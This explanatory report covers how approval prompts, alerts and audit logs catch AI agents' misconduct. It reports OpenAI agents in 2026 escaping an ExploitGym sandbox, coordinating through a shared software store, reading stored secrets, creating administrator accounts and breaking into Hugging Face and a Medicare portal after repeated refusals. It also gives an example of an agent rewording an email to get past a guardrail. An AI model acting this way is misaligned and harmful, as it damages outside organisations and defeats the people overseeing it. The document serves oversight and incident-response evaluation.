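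The results for review by a model matter most for evaluating approval gates. The model sent participants all seven overreaching actions, along with three required ones, so its miss rate was zero by the usual measure. The participants then approved 46% of the overreaching actions, which made the whole system's miss rate 46%. An evaluator who counts an action as caught when the guardrail sends it for approval will report a miss rate of zero instead of 46%.

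People who approved every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the required ones, so they could clearly tell them apart. They still did far better than Anthropic's testers, who blocked 14%. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- In Yan's study, seven of 18 prompts concerned overreach, so participants had frequent reasons to stay alert. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones.
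- Yan's participants had nothing to do except supervise the agent, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, where the prompts interrupted other work.
- Yan's prompts described actions in everyday language, with the amount or recipient. Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command.

A miss also means different things in the two studies. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many participants may have welcomed the call, so approving it does not mean they missed a danger. These two studies are not enough to separate the effect of rarity from the effects of wording or fatigue.

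Yan's simulation also had no real consequences, and its four categories were broad. Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with user-written rules, to even out the groups. The original random sample gave a similar result, with user-written rules blocking 25 points less than approval of every action.

### When more reviews make a system less safe

If each review takes some of a person's attention, a guardrail can weaken its own reviewers by sending them too much. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this argument into a model. The chance that the reviewer makes the right decision about a dangerous action is

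r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C, the reviewer catches everything. Each request after that lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at request 45 and a 20% chance from request 65 onwards.

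Turan applied the model to 125 actions of a coding agent, 83 of them labelled as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model, helped by fixed rules, scored each action's risk, and the guardrail sent the reviewer every action that scored above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired. Lowering the threshold reduces misses caused by low scores but increases those caused by fatigue.

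| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating all actions was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of them. Turan says this result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. One reviewer handles all requests without recovering, and one person labelled the actions. The set also contains unusually hard cases, so the best escalation rate for ordinary traffic could be very different.

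Anthropic's testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous actions as time went on, but they started from a much lower rate. They caught about 17% early on and 5% later, whereas Turan's fresh reviewer catches every one. If extra escalations lowered a team's catch rate from 17% to 5%, the guardrail would have to send the team more than three times as many dangerous actions for it to catch the same number.

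The guardrail in Turan's model can only allow an action or ask a person about it. A guardrail that can also block handles plainly forbidden actions better, because blocking them takes none of the reviewer's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first applies rules forbidding certain actions, then rules permitting low-risk ones, and leaves only the rest for a person to decide. In Anthropic's experiment, a rule against the plainly dangerous commands would have been far more effective than asking 1,053 people whether to approve them.

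Companies should also count approval requests per reviewer, not per agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures that include oversight saturating faster than people can intervene. If ten agents each send a manager six requests a day, each agent may look well configured on its own, but the manager receives 60 requests a day.

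### Why rare, irreversible actions are different

The arguments against approval prompts apply mainly to frequent ones. If a company asks for approval only for a few irreversible actions, its reviewers are less likely to be tired and the prompts take up little time. Anthropic accepts this exception and, in its announcement, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

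Even a poor reviewer can be worth the time when the possible loss is large. Suppose an agent proposes payments of EUR 100,000, one in 100 is wrong, and a wrong payment is lost completely. A manager who catches 13.6% of the wrong payments saves an average of EUR 136 per review (0.01 × 0.136 × 100,000). If a classifier checks each payment first and the manager adds only as much as Anthropic's testers did, six catches in 1,053, the saving falls to about EUR 5.70. That may still cover a minute of the manager's time. For a EUR 50 purchase, the saving with the classifier in place would be less than a cent. These estimates exclude the cost of refusing a correct payment, which could be substantial if the payment is urgent.

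A person may also know something that the classifier does not. When the classifier made mistakes in Anthropic's earlier tests, it had usually misjudged whether the user consented to an action, which the user can settle immediately. A large payment may also need approval from someone with the authority to commit the company's money, which a classifier does not have, however accurate it is.

Many file changes, by contrast, can wait for one review at the end. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the effect (some reports fall into both groups). The damage was permanent in 40% of the reports that showed whether it could be repaired.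 People are more likely to report serious losses, so the share among all mistakes is probably lower.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. Before then, it interrupts the user only for actions it cannot reverse, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage themselves in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed in the layer for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. However, the user must still approve the changes at the end and may skim a long list of them. The method also cannot recall an email or a payment.

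Some products stop asking about an action after a person has approved it several times. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that a short run of approvals is weak evidence that an action is safe. If an action goes wrong with probability p, the chance of ten good results in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is 25.9%. Ten approvals with good results cannot rule out a failure rate of one in four at 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate of 1% would take 299 in a row. The product they sell keeps asking about 13 of its 33 classes of action, however often a person has approved them.

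Even 299 approvals would be good evidence only if someone had checked the results. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If the system learns from a tired reviewer's approvals to stop asking, it will keep taking those actions without review.

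### What the approver needs to see

Even a rare approval prompt fails if it doesn't show the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, but sending the file would break the user's restriction because of the rows copied into it several steps earlier.

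Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 volunteers for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
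| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version put the user's own words at the top and stated the combined effect of the steps, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It linked that statement to the supporting records but did not tell the volunteer what to decide. Most of the improvement came from providing the information. Arranging it better improved results by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on several intermediate steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest versions.

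Volunteers also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts and approved slightly fewer harmless requests. These drawbacks are acceptable for a few irreversible actions but not for hundreds of routine ones. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and volunteers might have read less carefully if unsafe requests had been rare.

Hossain and colleagues also tested their tracking software as an automatic block, with no person involved. Two small language models carried out 240 runs containing malicious instructions. The block reduced the number of runs in which the agents completed a forbidden action from 110 to 13, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 of 240. Where software can trace the forbidden connection itself, blocking it is more reliable than relying on a reviewer to notice it.

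The software sometimes lacked the records it needed to decide. It also blocked those cases in the test, but Hossain and colleagues suggest sending them to a person with a note on what is missing. This matters more when records are incomplete. In a test with such gaps, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

Reviewers are unlikely to look for a problem that the prompt doesn't show. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed the defect and remained confident when the checks passed. A prompt should therefore state when an action is unusual and whether it can be undone. Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues relied heavily on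 risk and scope when deciding, and the researchers recommend making reversibility clearer.

### Who decides, and what exactly they approve

The person approving the purchasing agent's EUR 7,200 order needs the authority to spend the money and enough knowledge of the warehouse to judge whether the order makes sense. The choice of reviewer can also change the result. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one 45. These reviewers were simulated, so the gap may be a different size among real people, but a company should check whether its own reviewers disagree before treating their approvals as interchangeable.

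The warehouse manager who asked for the air filters should not also approve the order. This rule, called separation of duties, protects the company when the request was mistaken or dishonest. The agent must not be able to approve its own order either, including through a second agent that uses the same account. A developer working alone with a coding agent both makes the request and reviews the result, so separation is impossible. That is another reason to rely on automatic blocks and reversible changes in that case.

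Two approvers can still miss most dangerous requests. If each independently caught 13.6% of them, together they would catch 25.4%. The gain shrinks if the second person assumes that the first has already checked, so the second approver should decide before learning the first one's answer.

The system also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. If the action is irreversible, the request should either be refused after a time limit or go to a named deputy. For reversible actions, Yan suggests going ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Approvals should expire too. If the manager approves the order on Monday and the agent resumes on Thursday, the guardrail should check again that the supplier is still on the approved list and that the monthly budget still covers the total.

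An approval must apply only to the action that the person reviewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture for keeping agents within legal limits, which executes only the approved action and records each approval against a named person. To control the rate of escalation, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver when too many requests arrive. Narrowing the agent's scope seems better, since a second approver doubles the number of reviews just when people are overloaded.

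Files and scripts are harder to bind to an approval than purchase orders, which have only a few fields to compare. If the agent changes a report after a person approves sending it, the file name and recipient stay the same. The guardrail should store a hash of the contents with the approval and refuse to send the file if the hash no longer matches. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem with a prompt to run a setup script, where approving one short command authorises any code inside the script. Test cases should include a file and a script that change after approval.

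A refusal needs the same precision, because someone who refuses an order may object only to the supplier or may not want the purchase at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise the agent may submit five variations of the same request, each taking up more of the reviewer's attention.

### Article 14 and the difference between a button and oversight

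Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include systems that screen job applicants, but probably not an ordinary purchasing agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the Act as requiring that the people in charge can monitor for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. They must also remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

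An approval prompt lets people refuse a dangerous action but does not make them likely to do so. Of Anthropic's 1,053 testers, 910 approved the dangerous command when they could have refused it. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so these figures do not show that such a prompt would break the law. But a company relying on one would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective without measuring what its reviewers catch.

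The article also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as live face recognition. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is similar to the independent second approval described above, but it applies only to this use, where a mistake could lead to someone's arrest.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make effective oversight harder over time, because people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot its mistakes. They review existing research and report no new experiment. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction at important decisions. Adding friction to every decision can backfire, since a person who has to type "confirm" 50 times a day will soon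 do so without reading.

A company can test its own reviewers by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. It would occasionally insert a dangerous test request that the software never executes, and record whether the reviewer refuses it. It should also record how often reviewers refuse harmless requests, which Anthropic did not report. With 100 test requests and 60 refusals, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 50% to 69%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The test requests have to be rare and spread over months. If every tenth request were a test, reviewers would learn to expect one and would be more alert than they normally are.

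## How quickly alerts reached anyone in OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents

Unlike a request for approval, an alert usually reaches a person after an action has taken effect, so it can limit harm but seldom prevents all of it. Companies need alerts because some harm shows only across many actions, like the purchasing agent's forty overpriced orders, each within the agent's limit. Alerts are also the last chance to catch a dangerous action that a classifier or a reviewer let through.

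Three intervals measure how well alerting works:

- Time to detect: from the start of the harmful activity until an alert or a person identifies it
- Time to contain: from detection until the activity can do no further harm
- Time to notify: from detection until someone responsible at the affected organisation knows about it

Average detection time leaves out incidents nobody found, so a company with poor monitoring can still report a short average. Companies should also report how many planted test events their monitoring missed.

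### Four warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. While looking for answers to their test tasks, the agents got out of their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes four times when its staff or monitoring tools detected something wrong.

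| Date | What they noticed | Who looked at it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a shared software store as a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Leaders of incident response remained unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call responders | They traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue |
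| 5 July | An alert after the software store had failed | Incident responders | They took the store offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Incident responders | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access to the store, and the responders found that agents were using the store as a message board. The alert therefore worked, and the failure was in the decision that followed. OpenAI does not give the reason for that decision, but the responders may have expected strange network activity from a test of hacking skills.

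On 5 July, the people in charge did not know what their colleagues had found in May and June. They treated the problem as a break-in at one service and repaired that service. By 8 July, the agents had internet access and a message board again. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

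The agents first obtained non-public data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, including preparations on other companies' systems. The last of these actions was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two-thirds of the actions happened on the weekend, going by the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

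Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), a language model sorts the company's security signals, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The disclosure does not give the time of the first alert, so readers cannot calculate the time to detect from it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert of 19 July was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. No alert at OpenAI had concerned the attack on Hugging Face by 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI then connected its agents to that attack for the first time and told Hugging Face the same day.

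The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents, and much of the damage inside OpenAI that day came after the alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account.

OpenAI reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down by 23 July, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Time to contain was therefore five and a half hours measured to the first shutdown, or ten days measured to the last.

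The starting point matters as much. OpenAI detected the problem almost at once if the clock starts in late May, when agents first got forbidden internet access, but took about nine days if it starts with the theft of data from Hugging Face. An evaluator should choose the start and end points before looking at the results, and should record separately how long it took someone to act.

Almost all of this account comes from OpenAI. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. None of the four warnings fell within that period.

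### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's changes go further because its responders had received alerts and let the activity continue. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

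On 27 June, responders needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule would have required them to pause it unless they could prove the alert wrong, and they had just confirmed that it was right. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 13:03, even if the page had taken the full half-hour to arrive. That was 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

The drawback is that harmless runs will stop whenever responders cannot answer the question in time. OpenAI does not report how often that happens. It is also building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools to stop every run of a given type at once.

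OpenAI has also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a model reviews an agent's written reasoning and tool use. These monitors did not run on the July evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing.

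It is weak evidence about the next incident, however. OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the July runs are not a held-out set. The evidence also does not include a rate of false alerts. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, which the responders on 27 June did not do.

### The email that waited in a public mailbox

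In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to do routine research on public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI's statement that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

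Nobody noticed when an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health portal. OpenAI found the access in August, during a review of past runs that it had started after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government had not detected it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

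Documents that the government released on 23 November 2026 show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

- 19 June, around 4 to 5 am: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally.
- 10 September, 2:42 am: OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
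- 11 September, 2:12 pm: the agency's security team finds the email in its daily check of the mailbox.
- 14 September: after the weekend, staff begin testing whether the flaw is real.
- 15 September: they confirm it.
- 19 September: nine days after the email, the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the incident.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay as 84 days, counting from 18 June in US time to 10 September in Australian time. The actual delay was just under 83 days. The difference is unimportant here, but mixing time zones would badly distort a delay measured in hours, so every timestamp in an alert should use UTC.

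| | Attack on Hugging Face | Access to the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI found it | Investigation of an alert about another attack | Review of past runs |
| Time to detect | About 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Time to notify | Same day | 29 days until the email, 30 until someone read it |
| Did the affected organisation already know? | Yes | No |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first has some merit, because early reports also named three other Australian websites, and Marles later said the agent's use of those had been entirely normal. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and corrected it later. For 29 days OpenAI knew about the flaw in the portal and the agency did not, and anyone else who found the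 flaw could have used it.

The choice of mailbox added another day and a half before anyone read the message, and the weekend delayed the first checks. By the definition above, the measured delay should end when a responsible person acknowledges the message. If it ends when the message is sent, an email that nobody opens counts as a successful notification.

Australia has since decided to make such reports compulsory. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from November 2026, describes a duty for AI companies to report misaligned model behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator that can impose penalties. The government plans to legislate these measures in 2027. Until then, disclosure is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting requirement.

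### Detection over whole runs

In both incidents, many individual steps would have looked ordinary. An agent that requests a web page, is refused and tries another address may be correcting a mistake. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* made this point about the Hugging Face attack, where the danger developed over a sequence of actions and no single output could reveal it.

In October 2026, the data company Snowflake presented Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, a system that evaluates whole runs. It looks for agents that exceed a legitimate task and users who deliberately direct an agent towards harm. For example, an agent investigating a service outage might go beyond the approved diagnostics and try to break into another system.

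Before the analysis, the software removes access keys and user identities from the trace. A small, cheap model then screens every run and discards those that look harmless. A stronger reasoning model examines the rest using additional context, such as the person's role and testing permissions. It returns a decision, evidence, a short explanation and a confidence score. As in auto mode, the second model cannot catch problems in runs that the first one discarded.

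Snowflake used about 6,000 sessions by its own security testers, whose job is to attack systems, to test how context affects alerts. The system initially found risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts after it took account of what the testers had permission to do. This shows that context removes false alerts, but not that the system would still catch a tester who exceeded their permissions. Snowflake does not report planting any such case, and a detector that never raised an alert would have had the same score.

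In a second trial, the system analysed about 12,000 runs by engineers and flagged three people. One flag was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, triggered by software development that resembled network scanning. Precision was therefore 33%, but with only three flags the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

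Three other models reviewed every run, including those the system had cleared, and sent their disagreements to people. This is a sensible way to look for misses, although it can't find a danger that all three models overlook. Snowflake doesn't report what the review found, so the miss rate is unknown. It also doesn't report how long detection took. All of these results come from Snowflake, which plans to offer the system to customers.

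Context can also lead a model to miss a real incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that the network scanning came from an approved security test, and they let it continue. A model told only that "this run is a security test" might do the same. The context should state what the test permits, such as which machines it may touch, so the system can compare those limits with the agent's actions. An evaluator can check this by adding one out-of-scope action to an approved test.

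### How to test alerting

OpenAI plans to use automated probes to test its controls regularly, along with tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch. A company can run similar drills on a smaller scale. For the purchasing agent, it could put a file containing a fake supplier password in a folder the agent has no reason to open, then have test software open the file. The password unlocks nothing, so the drill is harmless.

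The test software should record when it triggers the event, when the alert appears, when a person acknowledges it and when the run stops. A single total wouldn't show which step was slow. On 19 July, for instance, an alert existed hours before anyone began to stop the runs. Some drills should also test the decision to stop, using an event for which the written procedure requires stopping the run. These drills fail if the responder lets the run continue, even after investigating the event correctly.

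Drills have to include nights and weekends, when most of the recorded actions against Hugging Face took place. The alert should go to a named person, and to a deputy if that person doesn't respond. Mailboxes for outside reports need the same test. A test message sent to Services Australia's mailbox in the early hours of a Thursday would have shown that a report could go unread until Friday afternoon.

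A few successful drills, like a short run of approvals, prove little, because it takes 59 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate of 5% at 95% confidence. The company should report the slowest deliveries along with the median, since one alert delayed all weekend can matter more than 50 that arrive within a minute.

Another test is whether an agent that tries the same forbidden action 200 times produces one alert with a count instead of 200 alerts. Grouping similar actions may not be enough in a large incident. Hugging Face's reconstruction sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, still far too many for a person to read as separate alerts. The alerts also have to be grouped by run, account and target.

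However, if the software groups a new attack with an old case that someone has already closed, nobody will look at the new attack. A drill can check for this by repeating an event after the first case is closed. It can also check whether related alerts appear together when different teams receive them. If the observations from May and June had been attached to the case on 5 July, the incident leaders would have known about the message board.

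The number of alerts a company can handle depends on its analysts' workload. Snowflake's system processes about 18,000 runs a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or up to 36. If each flag took 15 minutes to investigate, 36 would take nine hours, which is more than one analyst's working day. Snowflake does not specify how many of these flags a person has to review. A company should measure how many minutes its own staff spend on each alert. It should also measure the longest wait during a busy hour, because urgent alerts can be delayed then even if the daily average is acceptable.

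Finally, the alert has to lead responders to the right trace. The 19 July alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and OpenAI linked it to ExploitGym only later. In a drill, a responder given only the alert should be able to find the planted run, its owner and the control that stops it. The evaluator can time this and count the responder's mistakes. The test should run several agents at once, because if they share an account, it may not be clear which of them acted. The trace also has to be stored where the agent cannot change it.

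### When an alert is enough

An alert without a block lets harmless work continue, so false alarms cost only the analysts' time. It is a good choice if someone can stop or undo the action before it does much damage. Suppose a share *p* of flagged actions is dangerous, a dangerous one does damage *D* before anyone responds, and a false block costs *c*. Leaving out the cost of reviewing each flag, which is similar either way, blocking is cheaper when

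p × D > (1 − p) × c.

With the precision of 17% from the auto mode example, *D* has to be at least about five times *c* for blocking to be worthwhile. *D* depends on the time to contain. Say the purchasing agent mistakenly orders EUR 4,000 of useless goods, the company can cancel the order for free within 24 hours, and a false block costs EUR 50 in delay. On a Tuesday morning, a buyer reads the alert within an hour and cancels the order, so *D* is close to zero and an alert is enough. On a Friday evening, nobody reads the alert until Monday, when it is too late to cancel. The expected loss from letting a flagged order through is then EUR 680, compared with EUR 41.50 for blocking it. The same rule could therefore raise an alert during working hours and block at weekends.

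In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, also bases controls on how easily an action can be undone. Assaraf says, from a vendor's experience rather than a measurement, that requiring approval for every action on a live system makes agents nearly useless during an incident, when people most need quick answers.

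When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' guardrails blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own servers. These false blocks came during an emergency and would have been much more harmful to a company without a second model available. A company can test for this in its drills by sending old attack logs to the model it intends to use.

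OpenAI had a good reason not to block everything on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can carry out attacks. A guardrail that stopped every attack inside the sandbox would have made the result meaningless, but blocking attempts to reach outside systems would not have affected the measurement in the same way. Alerts were suitable for activity inside the sandbox, while its boundary needed blocks that did not depend on a single piece of software.

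Repeated blocks should also trigger an alert. According to Albanese, the Medicare portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around them. Each refusal was correct, but none led anyone to look at the run. A guardrail that counts refusals could page a person after the third or fourth, before the agent gets in.

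## What an auditor needs from the record

An alert can lead an investigator to the right trace, but the trace may not contain enough to establish what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what the agent did, whether that broke a policy, and who or what was responsible.

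An audit of this case should end in a verdict, which Nian and colleagues write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is the run in which it happened, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated the policy, r is the chain of people and software responsible, and σ is the record's protection against alteration. The framework has five conditions because each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record.

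### The five conditions, applied to one email

Suppose five actions in the run matter to the company's policies. The agent queried the customer database, made a request to the outside service and tried to send an email, which the guardrail blocked. A manager then approved a reworded email, and the agent sent it. The log has an entry for every action except the blocked attempt.

| Condition | Measure | Result for this log |
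|---|---|---|
| Actions recoverable | Relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| Actions recoverable | Fields kept ÷ fields needed, averaged over the logged actions | 87.5% |
| Whole run covered | Phases recorded ÷ all phases | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Whole run covered | Steps in the missing phases | 1 |
| Policy decidable | Rules the log can settle ÷ all rules | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
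| Responsibility traceable | Actions with a complete chain ÷ all relevant actions | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Record trustworthy | Protection against alteration, from level 0 to 3 | 0 |

The entry for the database query records the tool and the caller but omits the search terms and the results, so the auditor can't tell which customer data the agent retrieved. If a reconstruction needs all four of those fields, this entry has half of what it needs. The other three entries have all of their required fields, which makes the average 87.5%. Nian and colleagues measure entries and fields separately because a log can have an entry for every action and still omit almost all of the details.

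The run had four phases: collecting data, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending. If the log omits the blocked attempt, the run looks routine, and the auditor wouldn't think to ask whether the agent had reworded the email to get past the check. A log that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand, so the framework also counts the missing steps. These measures don't distinguish a phase that never happened from one the software failed to record. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need markers at the start and end of each phase.

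In this example, outside emails need approval, the agent may look up only the customer it is writing to, and the approver has to know about earlier blocks. Although the log contains 80% of the actions, an auditor can use it to check only the first of these three rules. Checking the second requires the missing search terms, and checking the third requires the missing attempt.

A chain of responsibility runs from the software that acted back to the person who started the run. In the example, the main agent passed the outside request to a helper agent, but the log doesn't record who gave the helper its task. The blocked attempt has no log entry, so it has no chain. That leaves three complete chains out of five. Nian and colleagues measure an incomplete chain only up to its first gap, so a log that names the tool, the helper and the employee, but not the main agent, gets credit for only two links.

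The last condition has four levels. Anyone with write access can change a level 0 log unnoticed. A level 1 log accepts new entries but no deletions or reordering, a level 2 log links its entries by hashes, and a level 3 log carries digital signatures that an outsider can verify. The example log is an ordinary database table at level 0, so someone could have altered any of the entries behind the other six results.

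Three further measures describe how much time and work an audit takes: the delay before a violation can be established, the average length of the recovered chains and the time needed to verify the log's integrity. Whether the run counts as auditable depends only on the other seven measures, which must all meet thresholds that the company chooses. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing these thresholds.

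Averages are a poor basis for such thresholds, because a log with 99% of all actions can still be missing the one email in dispute. A company should calculate the measures separately for each type of action and aim for complete records of irreversible ones. Since a log can't be used on its own to work out how many actions it lacks, the company also needs a count of actions from another source, such as the mail server or an independent sensor like the one in *guardscope*.

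### How one missing field defeats a rule

Suppose a rule requires prior approval for any outside email that contains customer data, and the agent sent 10,000 outside emails last month. For each email, the log records the time, the cost, the model, any approval and forty other fields, but not the text or whether it contained customer data.

The log shows an approval for 9,400 of the emails, so those complied with the rule whatever they contained. The other 600 went out without approval, which was allowed only if they contained no customer data, and the auditor cannot tell whether they contained any. Logging the temperature of the server room or every step of the agent's planning would not help the auditor find out.

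Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a rule needs a field that no potentially relevant log entry contains, checking the rule against the log returns ⊥ ("undecidable") instead of "comply" or "violate". This follows directly from their definition, under which a rule is decidable only if the log contains every field the rule requires.

By that definition, the whole email rule is undecidable, even though the approvals settle 94% of the cases. Evaluators should therefore report how many actions remain undecided as well as how many rules. A company may be able to investigate 600 emails by hand, for instance by finding copies on the mail server, but probably not 10,000.

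Evaluators should look for gaps in the log before the agent starts work. For each rule, they can run one action that follows it and one that breaks it, then give only the log to someone who did not watch the test. If that person can't tell which action broke the rule, the log is missing a field.

This approach works for rules that software can check. Nian and colleagues exclude rules such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", which require judgement about the text. For these rules, the log can only preserve what a human reviewer would need to make that judgement.

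### A decision record, field by field

The following record covers the second attempt to send the email. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
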